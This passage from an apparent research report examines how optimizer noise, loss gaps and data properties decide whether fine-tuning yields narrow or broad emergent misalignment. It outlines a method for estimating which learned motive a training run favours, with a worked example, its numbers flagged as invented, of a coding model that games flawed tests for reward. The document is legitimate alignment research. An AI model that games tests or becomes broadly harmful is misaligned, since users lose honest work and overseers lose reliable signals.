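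A model with only the narrow habit should score far higher than any of these averages. Before fine-tuning, the closely related Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct scored at least 97 for harmlessness on each of the 24 original questions. The runs with different schedules averaged 48 on those questions. A gain of two or four points is too small to count as a switch from one candidate to the other.

The search looked for runs that were better at a lower loss, so it would miss a run that learned the narrow habit if that habit has a slightly higher training loss than the broad change. But such a run would depart from the general trend, and the correlation of 0.84 on the 320 questions makes a large departure unlikely.

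### Did the schedules change the noise enough?

Changing the optimizer's noise does not seem to have changed which candidate won in this setting. We would expect this from the noise temperature if the loss gap is zero, so the experiment can't show that noise would matter as little when the candidates' losses differ.

The schedules may also have been too similar. The published training curves are for learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003. With the same batch size and gradient variance, the temperatures differ by only a factor of three. Curves for cyclic schedules with the same learning rate were nearly identical, and the cosine curves eventually converged. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found meaningfully different minima.

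A threefold difference in learning rate could have a large effect or almost none. Suppose a loss gap gives the broad change long-run odds of 1,000 to 1 over the narrow habit at the lower rate. Tripling the temperature divides the exponent in the odds by three, so the odds at the higher rate are 10 to 1. If 14 of the 29 runs used the higher rate, there would be about a one in four chance that none of them ended with the narrow habit. This calculation assumes that 300 steps are enough to reach the long-run odds, which is doubtful.

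A much larger change in the learning rate did have an effect in another experiment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 0.03 times the default rate. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the narrow task, but its misalignment, measured as the gap in alignment score from a model trained on secure code, fell by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 on a 10-point scale.

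That result doesn't isolate noise, because a lower learning rate also shortens every step. The model may have stopped at an earlier point on the same path. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early had a similar effect in some open models. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-code skill by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. Stopping early did not work for bad medical advice, where misalignment appeared after 39% of the task progress on average. No model could keep 90% of that skill and avoid misalignment, perhaps because the test questions about safety and harm overlapped with the training topic.

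The two studies are compatible because they held different things fixed. Zhang and colleagues compared runs with similar training losses, while Schreiber and Goldstein compared performance on the task. A model can write insecure code almost every time and still have a noticeably higher loss than it would after more training.

Results also vary between random seeds. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 ended 3.06 points less aligned after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code, and with another it ended 4.42 points less aligned. Three other open models showed significant misalignment with only one of two seeds. Some of this variation may be noise in the evaluation, but a test of optimization noise still needs several seeds for each schedule.

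### Is the narrow habit hard to reach?

A run might also fail to learn only the narrow habit because training rarely reaches that solution. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the broad solution needs smaller parameter changes and is more stable. A KL penalty for departing from the original model suppressed the broad change, but the change returned after a little training without the penalty.

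A model can still learn the narrow habit alone. Kaczér and colleagues mixed ordinary helpful answers into the bad training data, choosing answers to which misaligned models gave a much higher loss than an aligned model did. They left out refusals because these made the trained models less coherent. In effect, the added answers served as examples that distinguished narrow from broad misalignment, and the resulting models learned the narrow bad behavior without becoming broadly misaligned. A KL penalty blocked the narrow behavior as well.

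This makes the lack of distinguishing data a better explanation than an impassable barrier, but it doesn't explain why training favors the broad change when the data are uninformative. The broad change could have a slightly lower loss, occupy more volume, or lie closer to the starting parameters.

One could separate these explanations by taking a model trained on mixed data to have only the narrow habit, and continuing to train it on the bad examples alone. The first step would be to compare its loss on those examples with that of a broadly misaligned model. The training would then be repeated with several seeds and much wider ranges of learning rate and batch size, keeping the sum of the learning rates the same. A lower loss for the broad model would point to a loss gap. If the losses were equal but more noise made the model become broadly misaligned faster, basin volume would be a better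 explanation. If the model stayed narrow at every noise level, the outcome would depend on the starting point.

### What the starting model contributes

Zhang and colleagues also found that the model's activations before fine-tuning, the numbers it computes internally, partly predict where the misalignment will appear. They recorded these activations as the model read each test question, projected them onto 150 random directions, and used a linear model to predict how harmless the answers to that question would be after fine-tuning. The predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variance between questions. The typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 for a forecast that gave every question the average score.

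The starting model's representation of a question therefore seems to affect how far the narrow training spreads to it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each question's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, questions closer to that average drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. This difference is evidence that the pattern does not arise only because activations reveal the topic and some topics invite harmful answers from any model.

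A change that fades with distance is neither a strictly narrow habit nor a uniform change of character. When Li and colleagues instead told models to be evil, they found no consistent relationship with distance. They conclude that an "evil persona" is a poor description of emergent misalignment.

Nadaf (2026) reaches a different conclusion in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, based on experiments on one 14-billion-parameter model. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf identified a small set of activation directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. The intervention also removed the narrow behavior, so it did not produce the narrow candidate on its own. Nadaf also found no unusually flat directions in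 the loss, which curved about seven times as sharply along the related parameter directions as along random ones. This counts against a simple version of the volume explanation.

Both studies trace part of the cause to the model before fine-tuning. This fits the earlier calculation in which a motive's starting share could matter more than its advantage in reward. But neither study estimates the odds between two candidates, which is harder than predicting which questions get harmful answers.

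### Response length and other properties of the data

Small properties of the data can change the outcome even with the same optimizer. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The first phase reproduced emergent misalignment. In the second, about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse it, and the model stayed aligned when the risky training resumed.

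The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the third phase. Its apparent resistance had depended largely on the difference in length, which has no obvious connection to the model's motives.

This complicates the result from the 29 schedules, because that fine-tuning used the same kind of financial advice. A property such as length can change what the model learns from an example, and so which candidate training favors, even if the learning rate stays the same. The schedules may have had little effect because the dataset already strongly favored the broad change, and noise might have more effect with another dataset. Rao and colleagues did not test this possibility. Their finding about length concerns realignment and repeated misalignment, so it does not imply that the original effect was an artifact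 of length.

The format of the data affects the first round of misalignment too. Li and colleagues reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average by reformatting training examples without changing their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code. This is a far larger change than any Zhang and colleagues found between schedules at similar loss, but the models and tests differed, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

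*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that lengthening the prompts in the standard test substantially changes the measured misalignment in Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested the models trained under each schedule on the same questions, so prompt length can't explain the lack of a difference on those questions. But a schedule could still affect how far misalignment spreads to longer prompts, which a test of short questions would miss.

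## Estimating slack for a real training run

A developer with access to a run's checkpoints, data and optimizer settings can estimate how much slack the run leaves between two candidates. The procedure below starts from one checkpoint and combines methods developed for other purposes. The last step takes by far the most compute, because it repeats part of the run several times.

### Step 1: build a model of each candidate

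Prompting is the method that takes the least compute. The developer tells the checkpoint to act on one motive, then on the other, and compares the scores. Because both candidates have the same parameters, prompting can reveal a loss gap between them, but not a direction in parameter space or a difference in basin volume.

Fine-tuning gives each candidate its own parameters. In the gold-coin environment, the developer could train one copy of the checkpoint on episodes in which the agent takes the coin and leaves the cupcake, and another on episodes in which it takes whichever is nearer. Both copies should get the same number of examples and the same learning rate.

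Some candidates are hard to build because training tends to produce something else. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Anna and Ed wanted a model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves normally. They fine-tuned on the bad advice with a KL penalty for changing behavior in other domains. This worked for both LoRA adapters and steering vectors (vectors added to a model's activations). According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, which is a reason to measure which candidate training favors rather than rely on intuition.

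The two sets of examples should differ only in the motive. In particular, they should match in response length, which distorted Rao and colleagues' first results. Building several copies of each candidate from different examples also helps, since a property that varies between copies of one candidate probably isn't part of the motive.

### Step 2: score both on the run's own data

Both candidates process the same random sample of the run's data, and the developer records the difference in loss or reward on each example. The average difference estimates the loss gap, and its standard deviation is the paired noise. With n examples, the standard error of the gap is the standard deviation divided by √n. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, the sample size is

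n ≈ 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)²

For the running example's gap of 0.0002, the number of examples needed depends on how much the two models also differ for unrelated reasons:

| Unrelated variation per example | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7,800 |
| 0.005 | 13,000 |
| 0.05 | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | 49 million |

The first row is only approximate because a sample of that size would contain about eight cupcakes. Half a million examples is practical in supervised training, where scoring an example takes one pass through each network. But 49 million attempts is about nine times the number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole RL run.

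Sampling the distinguishing episodes separately takes much less compute. The developer estimates what fraction of all episodes they make up, then measures the difference in the candidates' scores on them alone. If the candidates score equally well on all other episodes, the gap is that fraction multiplied by the difference.

A small standard error shows only that these two networks differ, and the difference may have nothing to do with motives. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured how large such incidental differences can be. They trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models in matched runs that were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, one row of the batch contained one of two 194-token passages, depending on the run. All later data was the same. Across eight seeds, the final difference in held-out loss between the matched runs had a standard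 deviation of 0.0011, over five times the gap in the running example.

With eight seeds, Speck and Shepard could reliably detect a difference of 0.0013. At the same standard deviation, detecting a difference of 0.0002 would take about 250 matched pairs. A developer therefore needs several copies of each candidate, and should check whether the gap comes from the episodes where the motives conflict.

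### Step 3: measure the gradient between the candidates

Many training programs already report the gradient noise scale, tr(Σ) ÷ |G|², where tr(Σ) is the total variance of the per-example gradients and G is their average. Computing tr(Σ) directly is impractical, but the squared length of a minibatch gradient contains the same information. For a batch of b examples, its expected value is |G|² + tr(Σ)/b. Measuring it at a small batch size b and a large one B gives two equations, with the solution

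tr(Σ) ≈ (|g_small|² − |g_big|²) ÷ (1/b − 1/B)

|G|² ≈ (B|g_big|² − b|g_small|²) ÷ (B − b)

For example, suppose the squared length of the gradient averages 101 for single examples and 2.5625 for batches of 64. The total variance is then 100 and |G|² is 1, so the noise scale is 100 examples.

Merrill and colleagues used batches of 1 and 64 for the language models OLMo 1B and 7B. They averaged each quantity over 4,096 batches before dividing, because single estimates of |G|² are so noisy that they can be negative. When training runs on several GPUs, the estimate adds almost no overhead, because each GPU's gradient serves as the small batch and their average as the large one. Aach and colleagues used this method for the OpenGNS dataset and found that the ratio between the two batch sizes made little difference.

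The noise scale is supposed to predict the critical batch size, above which training stops using data efficiently. Merrill and colleagues also measured that size directly. From each checkpoint, they continued training with several batch sizes, scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. After 2 billion tokens, they picked the largest batch whose loss was within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller size.

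| Models | Gradient noise scale | Directly measured critical batch size |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 and 7 billion parameters | several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size | near zero at first, then levels off around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens |
| GPT models, 22 million to 1 billion parameters | up to about 1 million tokens | higher than the noise scale |
| Image generators | hundreds of images | higher than the noise scale |
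| Image classifiers | up to tens of thousands of images | lower than the noise scale |

The last three rows come from OpenGNS, where the mismatch was much smaller than in OLMo, partly because the two define critical batch size differently. In OpenGNS, Aach and colleagues set it at the batch size where training needs 20% more data to reach the same loss, while the OLMo criterion is closer to the largest batch from which training can still recover.

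Another reason is that the usual formula assumes equal curvature in every direction. Tao and colleagues explain that the underlying theory weights both signal and noise by curvature, but the formula omits this weighting. Aach and colleagues suspect that language models violate the equal-curvature assumption especially badly because some tokens are far more common than others.

When estimating slack, understating the noise scale makes training look more sensitive than it is. Suppose a run uses batches of 4 million tokens and has a measured noise scale of 17,000 tokens. The signal-to-noise ratio of one update, √(batch size ÷ noise scale), would be about 15, which suggests that a single update can detect very small differences. If the noise scale that matters for progress is closer to 17 million tokens, the ratio is about 0.5, and separating two candidates would take 1,000 times as many updates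 as first estimated.

However, the critical batch size is not a safe substitute. The OLMo measurements use a tolerance of 0.01, which is fifty times a gap of 0.0002, so a change in batch size could affect that gap without being counted as a loss of efficiency. Neither quantity is specific to a particular pair of candidates.

The developer can measure the relevant noise only along u, the direction from one candidate to the other. At the checkpoint, the program computes the gradient for each of K minibatches and takes its dot product with u. The mean of these dot products divided by their standard deviation is the signal-to-noise ratio for one update, with a standard error of about 1/√K when the ratio is small. Detecting a ratio of 0.1 takes about 800 batches, and detecting 0.01 takes about 78,000. With Adam, it is better to replace the gradients with the updates the optimizer would make, including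 its running averages from the checkpoint. The OpenGNS measurements can't be used for this because they cover only raw gradients.

The direction itself can be misleading. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, changing one row of text left the final weights 44% as far apart as those of models trained from different seeds, and the distance was almost the same whatever the text said. Most of this separation came long after the change, with the distance growing from 1.4 after 50 steps to 237 at the end of training. Candidates should therefore get only brief fine-tuning. Averaging the weights of several copies of each candidate before computing u also reduces the part of the direction that doesn't depend on what the text says.

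Measurements in RL have to use the run's own algorithm. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared policy gradients in simulated control tasks with a reference averaged over about two million attempts. GRPO's noise scale was larger for longer and more complex tasks. In one task, PPO had less noise than GRPO, but its average update was less well aligned with the true gradient, so an algorithm with little noise can still push toward the wrong candidate.

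The learning rate also matters. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports nearly identical learning curves for batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts when the learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size. *Two Clocks* (2026) derives a critical batch size for RL that falls as the learning rate rises, so a noise scale measured at one learning rate may not predict the result at another.

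### Steps 4 and 5: local volume and remaining updates

To compare volumes, the developer runs the sampler for the learning coefficient several times around each candidate, using the same settings, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference has to be precise because Watanabe's formula multiplies it by log n. At n = 1 million, an error of 10 in the coefficient changes the log odds by 138, enough to reverse almost any prediction.

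A cruder test is to add increasing amounts of random noise to each candidate's parameters until the candidate stops acting on its motive. If one candidate tolerates much more noise than another, it probably occupies a wider region. This test can reveal a candidate that only survives in a very narrow region, but it doesn't give odds.

To estimate how many effective updates remain, you need three things from the run: how often the model currently acts on each motive in episodes where the motives lead to different behaviors, what share of recent batches contained both behaviors with different scores, and the learning rates for the remaining steps.

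### Step 6: branch the run

The most direct test is to continue training several copies of the checkpoint, each with the data in a different order, and see which candidate each copy comes to resemble. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) used this kind of branching to study how sensitive networks are to SGD noise, training two copies of a network with different data orders and measuring the error along the straight line between their final weights. A rise in error along that line, called a barrier, indicates that the copies reached different basins. To estimate slack, a developer would instead test the final models on distinguishing episodes, because two models in different basins can still share a motive.

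The timing of the branch makes a large difference. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made a small change to one of two identical image classifiers and then trained both on the same batches. Changing a single weight at the start of training created a barrier between the final models. Just 0.5% of the way through training, the same changes had much less effect. At the halfway point, producing any barrier required noise one-tenth the size of the initial weights.

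Longer pre-training can make a language model less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the tasks, the last checkpoint produced the largest barriers. Longer pre-training also made OLMo less stable during fine-tuning on mathematics problems. The choice between two candidates may therefore still be open when RL begins.

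Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much variety late branching loses. They trained small language models that predict text one byte at a time, branched them at four points, and compared the disagreement between the final models with that between fully independent runs. If the branches share a fraction f of training, the share of disagreement lost is about

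0.857 × f^0.445

Branching halfway through training reduces the disagreement between branches by about 63%, and branching with a tenth of the run left reduces it by about 82%. If all branches from a late checkpoint end with the same candidate, the earlier part of the run may have already decided the outcome, and a fresh run could still end differently. The branches also need to train the same parameters as the real run, because LoRA branches disagreed only a quarter to half as much as branches that trained all the weights.

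Final loss varies too much between seeds to reliably show which candidate won. The table combines measurements of a 50-million-parameter model from *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), a 124-million-parameter model from *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), and a 300-million-parameter model from *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025).

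| Parameters | What differed between runs | Variation in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | initial weights and data order | standard deviation 0.0027 |
| 124 million | initial weights | average difference 0.011 |
| 124 million | data order | average difference 0.016 |
| 300 million | initial weights and data order | standard deviation 0.0082 |
| 300 million | initial weights | standard deviation 0.0076 |
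| 300 million | data order | standard deviation 0.0072 |

The figures for 124 million parameters are averages over all of training, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. The standard deviations are 13 to 41 times as large as a gap of 0.0002. With a standard deviation of 0.0027, detecting that gap from final losses would take about 2,900 independent runs for each candidate. In the 300-million-parameter model, changing both the initial weights and the data order produced little more variation than changing either one. If the two effects were independent, the combined standard deviation would have been about 0.0105, so almost any source of randomness seems to be enough to produce most of the variation.

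Models with similar losses can also behave very differently. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the initial weights differed, while the models' ability to predict text was relatively stable.

For models that are too expensive to train repeatedly, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating how noisy a test score is from the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single run. This can't replace branching, because checkpoints from one run will usually share the same motive even if another run would have produced a different one.

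A few branches give only a rough estimate of the odds. If all eight of eight branches end with candidate A, the 95% confidence interval for A's chance of winning still extends down to 63%. It would take 62 wins in a row to show with 95% confidence that the odds are at least 20 to 1.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer is training a language model to write code with RL, and the run has completed 4,000 of its 10,000 updates. Each update uses 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks, and the learning rate falls linearly to zero. Candidate A tries to do what the user asked, while candidate B tries to pass the tests, which earns more reward when a test is flawed. The developer hopes the run has enough slack for A to survive.

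The developer fine-tunes three copies of each candidate and scores them on 100,000 ordinary tasks. B earns 0.0009 more on average, but the standard error is 0.0013, so the estimate is far too imprecise. The developer then searches 200,000 tasks for ones with flawed tests, finds 210, and has each copy attempt each of them 16 times.

| Quantity | Sample | Estimate and standard error |
|---|---|---|
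| Share of tasks with a flawed test | 200,000 tasks | 0.105% ± 0.007% |
| Extra reward for B on those tasks | 210 tasks, 48 attempts per candidate | 0.19 ± 0.02 |
| Reward gap from flawed tests | product of the two estimates above | 0.00020 ± 0.00003 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio for one update | 2,000 batches | 0.06 ± 0.02 in favor of B |
| Learning coefficient of A minus that of B | 10 sampling runs per candidate | 15 ± 50 |
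| How often the checkpoint acts like B on flawed tests | 210 tasks, 16 attempts each | 10% ± 1% |

The volume estimate is useless because its error is larger than the difference. The gradient measurement is more informative, but it takes about a million attempts, a fifth as many as the entire run takes.

About 200 of the remaining 6,000 updates will include a task with a flawed test. At the current 10% rate, about 160 of those 200 will include both behaviors. The measured signal-to-noise ratio already averages over updates with and without flawed tests. Allowing for the falling learning rate, the total drift toward B over the rest of the run is about four times the accumulated noise (95% interval 1.1 to 7), so the updates favor B fairly reliably.

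B will not necessarily become dominant. The developer moves the checkpoint slightly along the direction between the candidates and finds that an average update raises the log-odds of acting like B by 0.0004, with a standard error of 0.00015. Because the learning rate is falling, the remaining 6,000 updates will have the same effect as 3,000 at the current rate, so the log-odds should rise by 1.2. The share of B-like behavior on flawed tests would then grow from 10% to about 27%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 47%.

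The developer checks this forecast with 12 branches that complete the run with different data orders. B's final share averages 31% across the branches (95% interval 26% to 36%), with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. B never exceeds 50%, but with only 12 branches, that count alone is consistent with up to a 26% chance that B ends with the majority. The shares themselves are more informative, and put the chance at about 1% if they are roughly normally distributed.

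In this example, A persists because the run is too short, even though the noise is fairly small. At the current learning rate, B would need about 5,500 updates to reach half. If the developer kept the rate constant for the remaining 6,000 updates, B would reach about 55% by the same calculation. The 12 branches use over seven times as much compute as the original run, so the developer would probably branch a smaller model or stop the branches early.

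### Where the estimate can go wrong

The constructed candidates may differ from the models that training would produce. For example, a model fine-tuned to pass tests might exploit every flawed test it sees, while a model that learned the same motive through RL might do so only when an honest solution fails. The gap would then be measured between the wrong pair of models. Comparing the branches with the constructed candidates on new kinds of tasks would help detect this.

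Fine-tuned behavior can also fade for reasons unrelated to reward. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, models that had seen a passage once had about 0.04 lower loss on it 50 steps later, but the difference was no longer detectable at the end of training. If a constructed candidate loses its motive during further training, the developer should check whether it also loses it when trained on data where both motives score the same.

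The estimate applies only to the checkpoint where the developer made it. The critical batch size of the OLMo models started near zero and rose rapidly, so gradient noise measured early in a run is a poor guide to noise later. The forecast also depends on the starting share, which was 10% in the worked example but could be much lower at an earlier checkpoint. Measurements at several checkpoints would show whether the forecast is stable.

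Some of these measurements can be made on a small model instead of a large one. In OpenGNS, models of different sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, had similar noise scales when their training losses were equal, so it is better to match checkpoints by loss than by training step. In OLMo, however, the critical batch size followed a similar course at 1 and 7 billion parameters, but the noise scale did not.

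Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between separately trained models shrinks slowly with size, in proportion to the number of parameters raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20. If that trend continues, models a thousand times larger would still disagree 25% to 58% as much, so chance could still affect which candidate wins.

Measured loss gaps between motives may transfer from small models to large ones less well than noise measurements do. A small model fine-tuned to scheme might score badly because it can't do the planning that scheming requires. The measured gap would then mostly reflect lack of skill, and it could shrink or disappear in a larger model that does the same planning easily.
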